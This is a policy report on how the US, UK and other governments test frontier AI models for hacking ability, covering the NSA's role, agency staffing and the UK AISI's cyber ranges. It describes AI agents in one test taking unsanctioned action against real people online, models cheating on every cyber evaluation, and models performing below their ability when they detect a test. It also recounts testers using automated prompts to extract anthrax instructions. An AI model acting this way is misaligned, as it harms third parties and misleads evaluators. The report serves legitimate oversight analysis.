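It also has several provisions on testing. One gave the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, working through its AI Security Center, 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships could include joint red-teaming, sharing threat intelligence, and help with vetting staff and guarding data centres. The main aim was to protect American models from theft, including by distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. This work could give the NSA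 a close view of how companies build and protect their models, but it is different from measuring whether a model is dangerous.

By the same deadline, 3 October, the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The science adviser and the National Cyber Director would review the submitted methods before any publication. Trump also ordered a plan for giving the agencies enough computing power, including secure AI facilities and a test range. Building these could ease the shortage of places to run large models on classified hardware.

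The public text contains nothing to replace Biden's instructions on testing models for nuclear, chemical and biological risks. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may cover these tests. CAISI still works on chemical and biological risks, and the Energy Department can keep testing models without a presidential memorandum. But no published order now requires anyone to run classified tests for any of the three risks, or requires the agencies to send their results to a civilian body.

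### What is known of the August framework

The White House met its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, administration officials discussed the framework with leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Most of what the public knows about it comes from people who spoke to journalists around the time of that meeting.

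Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (*Wall Street Journal*) that the framework applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Closed models are available only through the developer's own service or its partners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the government, while SpaceX and Meta might not. The people who spoke to the *Journal* thought companies and officials could disagree about what counts as state of the art.

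A standard that compares models with the best ones available would change as models improve. Suppose the best model in August can break into a well-defended company network, and three better models exist by the following spring. A new model that matches the August model might then escape review, even though it could do the same damage to a company that had not improved its defences. A fixed capability threshold would still cover it. The classified benchmark may use a fixed threshold, but outsiders cannot check.

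The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The government can still test these models once their weights are public. The NSA can copy them onto a classified computer without asking anyone, and can give them secret tasks without showing those tasks to a company. But the government loses advance warning. If testers find a problem in a closed model, its developer can correct or withdraw it, but nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. Hospitals and banks also get no head start on fixing the flaws that an open model could find. *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, published in *Campus Technology*, argues that the exemption will become harder to defend if open models approach the hacking ability of closed ones.

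OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three companies most affected, reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, according to *Politico* reporting that Campus Technology summarised. They asked the government not to interfere with A/B testing during development, in which a company compares versions of a model, and the White House agreed. The White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations.

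On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, asked the administration to explain how it would judge models, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They wanted a public answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They worried that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. The White House still had not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

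The NSA had meanwhile become more open about its aims. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience, "We want access to all the models." He did not name the companies the agency was talking to or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a model through a company's service, running it on government computers or testing it against classified networks. Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the voluntary programme had started. The agency was using commercial models by then, including versions of Mythos, but that doesn't show it was evaluating them under the order.

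### The reported rejections

The order describes a voluntary system in which the government looks at a model for a few weeks and has no power to stop it. But on 6 December 2026 VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delayed them. He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

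VandeHei did not name the models, give dates, or say how many models he meant by "several." He attributed the rejections to the administration as a whole, so the NSA may have made the decisions or only supplied the test results. He did not say what legal power officials used, if any. "Rejected" might mean that officials told a company not to release a model, sent it back for better safeguards, or declined to let agencies use it. He wrote that it was not entirely clear why the administration kept its heavier regulation quiet.

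There is better evidence that the government has taken at least one model out of use. The Congressional Research Service wrote in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. According to Ramkumar, two versions of Mythos shut down. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute between the administration and Anthropic. The government later lifted the restrictions. These accounts appear to describe the same episode, which may be one of the cases VandeHei had in mind.

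That episode shows how a model can be taken off the market without any breach of the order. The ban on compulsory licensing covers only section 3, so officials can test a model under the voluntary framework and then use export law to act on what they learn. It is unclear whether they did so with Anthropic, since the suspension came before the framework was complete.

Officials can also get companies to cooperate without issuing an order. In the summer, for example, they asked companies to pause their encryption research. A company might agree because it shares the government's concern or because it has a lot to lose by refusing. Campus Technology lists federal contracts, research funding and export controls among the government's sources of influence. NSPM-11 also requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.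 Companies had already seen the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax limits on military uses of its models, although a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. Industry executives told the *Journal* that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up later.

OpenAI delayed its latest models in the summer while the administration finished the framework, Ramkumar reported. It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether such a delay is ordinary caution, voluntary cooperation or the first effect of an unofficial licensing system.

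There is good evidence that the government has sometimes stopped or delayed models. The claim that it does so regularly, with the NSA at the centre, rests mainly on one article with unnamed sources. If that claim is correct, testing is voluntary under the legal text but less so for companies in practice. Bills before Congress would make some pre-release testing compulsory, which would at least put any such power into a public law.

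### CISA's part

CISA and the NSA jointly built the benchmark, but the NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, and CISA's director only advises. CISA also had a smaller part than the NSA under Biden's memorandum. The NSA was to build classified tests, while CISA continued to apply the civilian institute's guidance to critical infrastructure.

Most of CISA's work under the order concerns defence once powerful hacking models exist. Section 2 gave it 30 days to issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies to speed up the defence of their networks. It must also expand programmes that offer AI tools to defenders. Where appropriate, it should help state and local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models. Developers are unlikely to include a small hospital among their early users, so CISA's help could matter a good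 deal.

CISA and the NSA also advise the Treasury on a clearinghouse for software flaws. It is meant to stop organisations scanning the same software without coordinating, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which to fix first. This work takes much of the same skill as testing a model, since someone who can tell whether an AI-generated flaw report is genuine can also mark a model's answers. But the clearinghouse exists to repair software, and its staff could do that well without assessing any model.

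CISA was weak when it took on these duties. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, pointed out that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. CISA also had no Senate-confirmed leader, and the White House had proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. In that position, CISA will struggle to challenge the NSA's interpretation of a test, even when it has the right to be consulted.

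### The Super Intelligence Force

In May the intelligence side asked for a testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence. The June order did not create one, but on 4 October Trump gave the director, Jay Clayton, a broader role as head of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The task force will coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new* (2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

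Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. None of these people comes from the Commerce Department, although the published lists may be incomplete.

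VandeHei thought the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" helped explain the choice of Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies. This is plausible, but it is his inference. The task force's remit is much wider than testing. Days before announcing it, Trump met the heads of the big AI companies and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which they would in effect police themselves. By mid-October the task force was concentrating on using current law to make companies behave responsibly, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026). That approach would suit a government that has promised not to license models but still wants some control over them. The task force has 120 days to produce a report, which would be due on 1 February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement.

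## How do Britain and other countries combine security staff with civilian testers?

The UK AISI, part of the science department, negotiates access to models, runs the tests and publishes many of the results. The security agencies supply some of its staff, advise on some of its tests and receive unpublished findings. Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the NSA decide that a model hacks well enough to need special handling, but no British official has that power.

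Like the American scheme, the British one depends on the companies' consent, because the institute has no legal power to make them share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It has still had good access, and its staff had tested more than 30 leading models by the end of 2025 (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement (The Star, 2026, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*).

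### Staff and leadership

The institute's roughly 100 employees came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and The Star describes them as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and codebreakers. It is unclear how many came from the agencies, or how many of those are only on loan. Specialists on loan can keep up with current intelligence and later bring machine-learning skills back to their agency, whereas people who have left an agency bring knowledge of attackers that slowly goes out of date.

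AISI's announced secondment schemes are with its foreign counterparts. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes a partnership with Canada's institute that allows staff exchanges. An agreement with the American institute a few weeks earlier also covered transfers of experts.

For about a year, the institute's strongest link to the agencies was its director, Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer. He was in charge when the institute tested Mythos, but he no longer runs the institute. Because the link came from his own career, it lasted only as long as his appointment. The introduction to *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) names Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell as the institute's directors. De Zoete had earlier advised Rishi Sunak on AI when Sunak was prime minister.

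In May 2024 the institute's advisory board also included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser, alongside the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. By 2026 the institute's website described the board as including "national security and machine learning leaders" but named only Bengio, so it is unclear whether Keast-Butler was still a member. Board members can give advice and raise concerns, but they do not decide how a model scores.

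Most of the AI Security Institute's technical leaders came from AI companies and universities. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer until September 2026, came from OpenAI. She has since become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The British arrangement therefore adds security knowledge to a machine-learning organisation, the reverse of what the NSA has to do.

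The institute also has direct access to the prime minister. Its directors wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 to warn that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. Burnham read out parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and promised to publish it that afternoon (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

### The change of name

On 14 February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government wanted it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Beaumont later called its new remit clearer and more focused, and listed exercises and briefings with "national security partners" among the year's achievements. The exercises and briefings helped officials plan for abilities that models did not yet have.

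The institute still does some research that security agencies would have little reason to do. According to AISI's list of its own posts, in 2026 it published research on chatbots that flatter their users, on whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, and on how much AI speeds up common office tasks.

The government announced a partnership with Dstl, the defence laboratory, as AI companies were starting to sell their models for military use. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, criticised the change, warning that superficial scrutiny in the name of security could get these models approved before they were ready. She wanted safety-critical evaluation to be independent of partnerships with industry.

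The institute does not formally approve models, but a defence ministry that wants to buy one could easily treat a reassuring test result as approval. Khlaaf's concern about independence is also reasonable, because the institute needs the goodwill of the companies whose products it tests, and adding defence scientists does not change that.

### What Dstl contributes

Dstl's most obvious contribution is its knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. In May 2026 The Star described four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced instructions. That took machine-learning skill, but checking the instructions is a job for a weapons scientist.

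Dstl's scientists are natural people to ask for help, but outsiders can't easily tell what part they play in the institute's tests. In the summaries of its posts from February 2024 to October 2026, AISI mentions joint work with the NCSC twice and never mentions Dstl. This is only weak evidence that Dstl does little, because any work it did on weapons would probably be secret.

Dstl also belongs to the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government announced in November 2024. Other members include GCHQ, the NCSC, the UK AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and the universities of Oxford and Belfast. LASR studies how AI is changing cyberattack and defence, and how to protect AI systems from tampering and theft. Testers can use that research, for instance to learn new ways to attack a model. But the research doesn't require measuring how dangerous a new commercial model is, and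 it is unclear whether Dstl runs such tests, through LASR or otherwise.

### Joint work with the NCSC

The NCSC's role is much better documented. In September 2025 the NCSC and the institute examined whether the software industry's practice for handling security flaws would also work for AI safeguards. A researcher who finds a software flaw normally tells the maker privately and allows time to fix it before publishing. The NCSC has years of experience with this practice, and the institute regularly finds ways around safeguards that it has to report to developers. On 30 March 2026 the two published joint advice on how defenders can use AI, for example to leave attackers fewer openings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

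The institute needed the NCSC more urgently that summer. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. The testers had given AI agents access to the open internet, to match the tools a real attacker would have, and had turned off some safety filters. They ran the same challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

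AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests and rebuilt its security with the NCSC's support. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how staff design the tests and the systems they run on. By 1 October the institute could resume most of its work.

The incident is a reason to have security staff close at hand, because people who defend networks for a living think about what could get out of a system, and machine-learning researchers may not. But it does not show that a security agency would have avoided the problem. AISI noted that several other organisations had similar incidents, and an agency that gave capable agents open internet access would have run much the same risk.

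### The small network in April

The institute's cyber tests began with public hacking puzzles. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that these were unrealistic and too simple, and rarely included the monitoring that a real intruder has to avoid. The institute therefore moved to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive software. On *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page for the American security company SpecterOps, the institute thanks the company for helping to design and build its earlier ranges.

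One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would usually take a skilled human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks.

The institute concluded from the Mythos result only that the model could exploit systems with weak security, and it advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep proper logs. The test network had no active defenders, and Mythos failed to finish another range that simulated industrial equipment. Its results kept improving as testers allowed it more computation, up to the limit they had set, so the test may have understated what a patient attacker could do with it.

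### The hardened network in December

The institute then spent five months on a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

Many company networks use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Zero Energy has three separate installations of it, for the corporate, management and research parts of the company, so an intruder who controls one does not automatically control the others. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software monitors the computers. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in, whereas each earlier range had a weak path for the model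 to find.

Each model started on a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login. It had to take control of the research section by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an intruder can often use in place of the password. The testers told the model this goal but gave it no other help.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

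Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence that the model is reliable, but it could still fail sometimes. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would get twelve in a row about once in twenty tries (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the true success rate on this network is probably above 78%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a little harder to interpret because it leaves out runs that did not finish. If some of those stopped because the model was stuck, its real record is worse than 11 out of 11.

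The institute also disclosed that a misconfigured router in the set-up let a model fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. The model could then reach protected internal services without first taking over an outward-facing machine, which can be among the hardest stages of a real attack.

The models still had to notice the error and work out how to use it, and real networks have misconfigured routers too. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably could have used the same error but made no progress, so the new models are probably more capable than the old one. But the result doesn't show that the Astra models could have reached the hardened network's internal services if the router had worked properly, only that they could take over the network once they had reached them.

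Other conditions made the attack easier. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. No security team was watching, and no person or AI responded to alarms. A Windows feature that protects stored login details was off because it did not work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. But Zorz notes that the models might have done better with improved scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person to guide them. The network also lacked the forgotten old machines and careless users that often help intruders in real companies.

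The models did things the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. De Zoete wrote on X that the institute had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the results as a rapid advance since April. That description is fair even with the router error, because the April network had weak defences and a planted route.

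### How much did security staff contribute?

On the public evidence, the NCSC helped make Zero Energy realistic but did not run the test. AISI says it built its harder ranges "in consultation with" the NCSC. A private company supplied much of the practical knowledge of how intruders move through a network, and AISI's own staff ran the models. The NCSC's review did not prevent the router error, but a review of a network's architecture would not necessarily catch one device that someone later misconfigured.

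The NCSC did more after the testing was finished. On the day the institute published its results, Peter Haigh of the NCSC argued in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Having the institute measure the model and the NCSC advise defenders suits both bodies. Companies are used to taking security advice from the NCSC and may never have heard of the institute.

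The agencies may have contributed more than the published results show. They could have told the institute which techniques hostile states use, or which defences stop them, and neither side would publicise it. The Star reports that the institute keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

Even so, the results weaken the claim that only a signals-intelligence agency can test a top model's hacking ability. Over four days in mid-November, shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, the institute tested an early copy that lacked the usual protections against hacking, according to Constantin. It ran a demanding test with a clear result, which it judged to support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical", the company's label for very dangerous hacking ability. The work required no classified networks or secret tasks, as far as outsiders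 can tell, but it did require a cooperative developer and money for a specialist contractor.

Civilian testers also found problems that a network specialist might miss. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A tester who only checks whether the model reached the goal would mistake successful cheating for skill. The institute had also shown that limits on computation change how capable a model appears and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving.

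AISI estimated in 2026 that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, anyone could download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra starting sometime between about March and June 2027. The White House framework exempts American open-weight models from review, so its designers need to know how large the gap is. AISI also worked with CAISI on a public assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they found trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

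The December test could not show how the Astra models compare with the best state hackers or what the models would do on a classified network, and it provided no evidence about weapons. The institute still needs the agencies to answer those questions.

### France's INESIA

In January 2025 the French government set up INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, as a partnership between four existing public bodies rather than a new organisation. The four are ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, a computer science research institute; LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a unit of data specialists that helps regulators examine digital platforms. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for business jointly coordinate them.

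A security body therefore helps to lead the French arrangement, but it is not a spy agency. The secretariat coordinates defence and security policy across ministries. ANSSI, which is part of it, defends networks, while separate services collect foreign intelligence. GCHQ and the NSA do both, so a developer that hesitates to show its model to either of them would have less reason to worry about ANSSI. Because of this separation, however, ANSSI learns about attackers mainly from the break-ins it investigates and from what other services choose to tell it, whereas the NCSC is part of GCHQ, whose staff also watch foreign hackers.

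The partnership gave France people with relevant skills straight away. Inria has machine-learning researchers, and LNE has long experience of the measurement problems that make AI tests hard to repeat. But staff who stay with their old employers keep their existing duties, so France may find it harder than Britain to put a large team on one model for a fortnight. The UK AISI has worked with Inria since February 2024, before INESIA existed.

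### Australia's signals agency

Australia is closer to the British pattern, with a civilian AI Safety Institute in its industry department. The institute opened in 2026, after Leung had visited Australia to meet government leaders. In May, the British and Australian institutes agreed to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings.

The Australian Signals Directorate, like the NSA and GCHQ, gathers foreign intelligence and also runs the country's cyber defence centre. Its best-documented work on AI is security advice. In January 2024 the centre published *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for organisations on using AI systems safely, with partners including American, British and Canadian cyber agencies. The guide covers threats such as tampering with training data and stealing a model, but it gives the directorate no role in deciding which models are dangerous.

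Canada similarly has a civilian institute in its industry department and a separate signals agency that includes the national cyber centre. Among these countries, only the United States has publicly given the head of a signals-intelligence agency the power to decide how the government classifies a commercial model. The American order is also narrower than the UK AISI's work, because its testing section covers only hacking. The UK AISI can test whether the same model can hack, can help with biological weapons or tends to act against its users' wishes, so it can notice when a model that seems safe in one respect is dangerous in another.

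Britain also spends much more on its civilian testers than the United States does. The UK AISI has £66 million a year (about $88 million), while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. To copy the British arrangement, the United States would have to fund a larger civilian institute as well as change who makes the decision.

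## Do the agencies have enough machine-learning skill, staff and money?

Tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters, while the UK AISI has about a hundred technical staff. Yet the AISI produced some of the clearest public evidence this year of how well AI models can hack. Size is therefore weak evidence of whether an agency can test these models. An agency needs people who know how to work with language models, and outsiders can't tell how many the NSA has. On its page for the *Super Intelligence Security Center* (formerly the AI Security Center), the NSA claims superior talent and decades of expertise but gives no staff number.

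### What a security specialist would have to learn

A good intrusion specialist knows how a real attack unfolds and can tell whether a model's output would work. But they may never have built a test for an AI agent, gotten a model to perform at its best, drawn conclusions from a dozen runs, or considered whether a model behaved differently because it was being tested. Some of these skills are much easier to learn than others.

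Building test environments is the closest to what security staff already do, because they use practice networks to train people. Testing an AI agent is different because testers may run it a hundred times, and the network has to return to exactly the same state after each run. If the agent leaves a stolen password in a shared folder, it can find the password on the next run, and the testers will credit the model with a skill it lacks. If a simulated server crashes and nobody notices, they will record a failure the model didn't cause. Even experienced testers make such mistakes, as the UK AISI's misconfigured router showed.

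A network engineer could probably learn this work in a few weeks. Free software helps. The AI Security Institute wrote its tests in Inspect, an open-source framework it built, which includes ready-made parts for running agents and grading their answers. A security agency can install Inspect on a closed network and add secret tasks without sharing them.

Statistics matter because realistic tests are slow, so testers often have few results. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a certain network on each attempt. If *p* is that chance and *n* is the number of attempts, the chance of at least one success is

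1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With ten attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is about 40%, so about six times out of ten the testers would see only failures and might report that the model can't do the task. An attacker who lets the model try 100 times would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The testers would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

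A large number of tasks can also be misleading. Imagine a test with 100 tasks, 20 on each of five simulated networks. A model that understands one network will tend to do well on all 20 of its tasks, so the results are not 100 separate pieces of evidence. Statisticians estimate the effective number as

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *N* is the total number of tasks, *m* is the number on each network, and *r* measures how closely results on the same network resemble each other, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *r* is 0.5, the 100 tasks carry about as much information as 9.5 independent ones. A tester who ignores this will treat small differences between models as real.

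The agencies should have little trouble finding people who know statistics. The NSA employs many mathematicians, and codebreaking depends heavily on probability. An intrusion specialist doesn't need to master statistics if a statistician helps design the test. CISA and smaller agencies may have fewer mathematicians and statisticians.

Elicitation is harder to learn. For example, a scaffold might cut off any tool output longer than a page, so that a model scanning a network never receives the line listing the vulnerable machine and stops without finding it. Someone with experience of agents would suspect the scaffold before concluding that the model can't do the task. The basics probably take weeks to learn, but much of the skill comes from long experience with particular models, and part of it goes out of date when a new model arrives.

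Secrecy makes it harder to borrow this skill from developers. Ordinarily, testers who get a surprisingly low score can show their set-up to the developer's engineers, who may quickly spot the problem. If the benchmark is classified, testers can't show the tasks to engineers who lack a clearance. They can still run unclassified tasks through the same scaffold and compare the scores with the developer's, which would expose the largest faults in the set-up.

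Testers must also decide how much effort to spend on each model. The AI Security Institute lists this as an unresolved question, because the amount of tuning affects how close testers get to a model's limits and whether they can compare two models fairly. The amount of effort could also affect decisions under Executive Order 14409. If NSA staff spend three weeks on one company's model and three days on another's, only the first might cross the classified threshold, even if the two are equally capable.

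The scarcest skill is noticing that a model is behaving differently because it is being tested. The institute warned in 2024 that someone could manipulate an AI system to fail particular evaluations. Recent models' written reasoning also sometimes includes remarks that a task looks like a test. Evaluators will think a model is safer than it is if it performs below its ability during tests, and they will misjudge how it treats customers if it behaves unusually well when a task looks like a test.

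Security staff can help make tests realistic, because network defenders already build decoy computers that have to look real to intruders. A realistic test reduces the risk that a model will hold back, but doesn't remove it. To find out whether a model is holding back, researchers compare its behaviour on obviously artificial tasks and realistic ones, give it extra training to see whether its score suddenly jumps, or examine the activity inside the model while it works. The last two methods need more access than a developer normally gives its customers. They also come from a young field, and experts still disagree about what the results mean. A cyber specialist is unlikely to learn these methods quickly, so an agency would do better to hire or borrow a researcher.

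### Fewer people than in 2025

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk. It lost more staff during its parent department's shutdown in 2026. By August it had about 2,200, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce cuts* (2026).

CISA is now trying to recruit. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, plans to hire about 330 people, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin has said it may need roughly 600. About 250 recruits were waiting for clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). They had tentative offers but no start dates, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If all of them arrive and nobody else leaves, CISA will have about 2,450 people, still a quarter fewer than in January 2025. Andersen is giving priority to operational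 teams and regional staff, so few of the new hires are likely to test AI models.

The administration's plans also conflict, because CISA is recruiting while the White House budget request for 2027 would eliminate about 870 of its posts. House appropriators have instead advanced a bill with about $400 million more than the White House requested, including $31 million for critical hires. People considering a job at CISA might reasonably wonder whether it will last.

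Nobody has published a count of the skills that CISA lost. In August five House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, to investigate. They asked which programmes had suffered and whether CISA was hiring to replace the lost expertise (Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw, 2026). The GAO confirmed receiving the request but had not yet decided whether to investigate.

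The NSA's losses are harder to measure because the size of its workforce is classified. About 2,000 people left in 2025, according to three anonymous sources in Defense One's *NSA has 2,000 fewer people now, meeting Trump-admin goal* (2025). A Maryland fact sheet put the agency's workforce at 39,000, which would make the loss about 5%. The percentage was probably higher among civilians, since The Record reported a target of 8% of civilian staff, or 1,500 to 2,000 posts. That target implies the NSA had about 19,000 to 25,000 civilians before the cuts. Those civilians included administrators as well as people who attack and defend networks, so the loss of technical skill could be much larger or smaller than the overall figure suggests.

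Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Defense One (2025) that departures hurt the NSA more than other agencies because it depends on an "extremely purpose-built workforce". That seems right for codebreakers and hackers, whom the agency trains over years in work that hardly exists elsewhere. It applies less to people who test AI models. Companies and universities train them too, so the difficulty is persuading them to join the agency.

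The NSA also lost leaders. The Trump administration fired the agency's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025, and an acting director ran it until the Senate confirmed General Rudd in March 2026. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes a politically motivated purge that could make it harder for the NSA to coordinate the testing. Six months after his confirmation, Rudd began the reorganisation that gives AI its own mission centre.

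The new centre needs a director and experienced managers. *Trump's Spy Agency 'Begging' Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* (Francis, 2026) quotes a former official who told the *Washington Post*, "They are begging people to come back, especially leaders." The official also said Rudd had admitted not knowing how the reorganisation would work and planned to make quick decisions that he could reverse. This is thin evidence, because it comes from one unnamed person who may dislike the changes. The timing is awkward either way, because the NSA has to set up a new testing programme while many of its managers are changing jobs and a reorganisation that began a decade ago under an earlier director is reportedly still unfinished.

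### Pay and citizenship

Ordinary federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000 a year, while the leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times that, including shares. Some people may accept the lower pay to serve their country or to do work that no company can offer. The UK AISI is also at a disadvantage on pay, to some degree. Its budget of £66 million a year is about £660,000 per technical employee, but that has to cover salaries, computing, contractors and other costs.

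Congress has let some agencies pay more. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, built a separate personnel system for cyber staff. Hysen (2024), then the department's chief information officer, conceded in testimony to Congress that the system took too long to launch and at first missed its hiring targets. More than half of the people in it were at entry or developmental level. However, 94% stayed for at least two years, compared with an average of 80% in the technology industry.

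So the department had more trouble attracting people than keeping them. But the figures predate the 2025 cuts. Walkinshaw told Nextgov/FCW that rebuilding CISA would be very difficult because cyber workers had seen colleagues forced out and officials publicly criticise their work. Higher pay may not make up for that, particularly for people who can easily find work elsewhere.

Section 2 of President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, gave the government's personnel office 60 days to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the United States Tech Force, a programme for bringing technologists into government. The new hires may help agencies defend their networks. But cybersecurity is the skill agencies already have most of, and the order has no similar provision for hiring people who know how to elicit a model's abilities or study its behaviour.

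Citizenship requirements rule out many of the remaining candidates. With limited exceptions, only citizens can get American security clearances, and GCHQ recruits British citizens. Many AI researchers in both countries come from abroad. Some have become citizens and can apply, though relatives and colleagues in other countries may slow the investigation. The others can't join a classified test team but can still do unclassified evaluations, so a civilian institute has a larger pool to choose from.

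Even unclassified work may become harder for foreign researchers. When the Commerce Department temporarily restricted two Anthropic models in June, it ordered the company to suspend access by any foreign national, according to the Brennan Center. A similar order could stop foreign researchers from testing a model that their colleagues were allowed to use.

### How long a recruit waits for clearance

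The review window under Executive Order 14409 lasts up to 30 days. A recruit from an AI company will usually need a top-secret clearance to help with the classified tests. Contractors now wait an average of 243 days for one, according to ClearanceJobs: 20 to start the process, 97 for the investigation and 126 for officials to decide whether to grant it.

243 ÷ 30 = 8.1

So eight full review windows would pass before the recruit could take part. Someone who applied on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed the order, would be ready on 31 January 2027. AI models took roughly as long as that wait to go from completing the UK AISI's weakly defended test network to taking over its hardened one.

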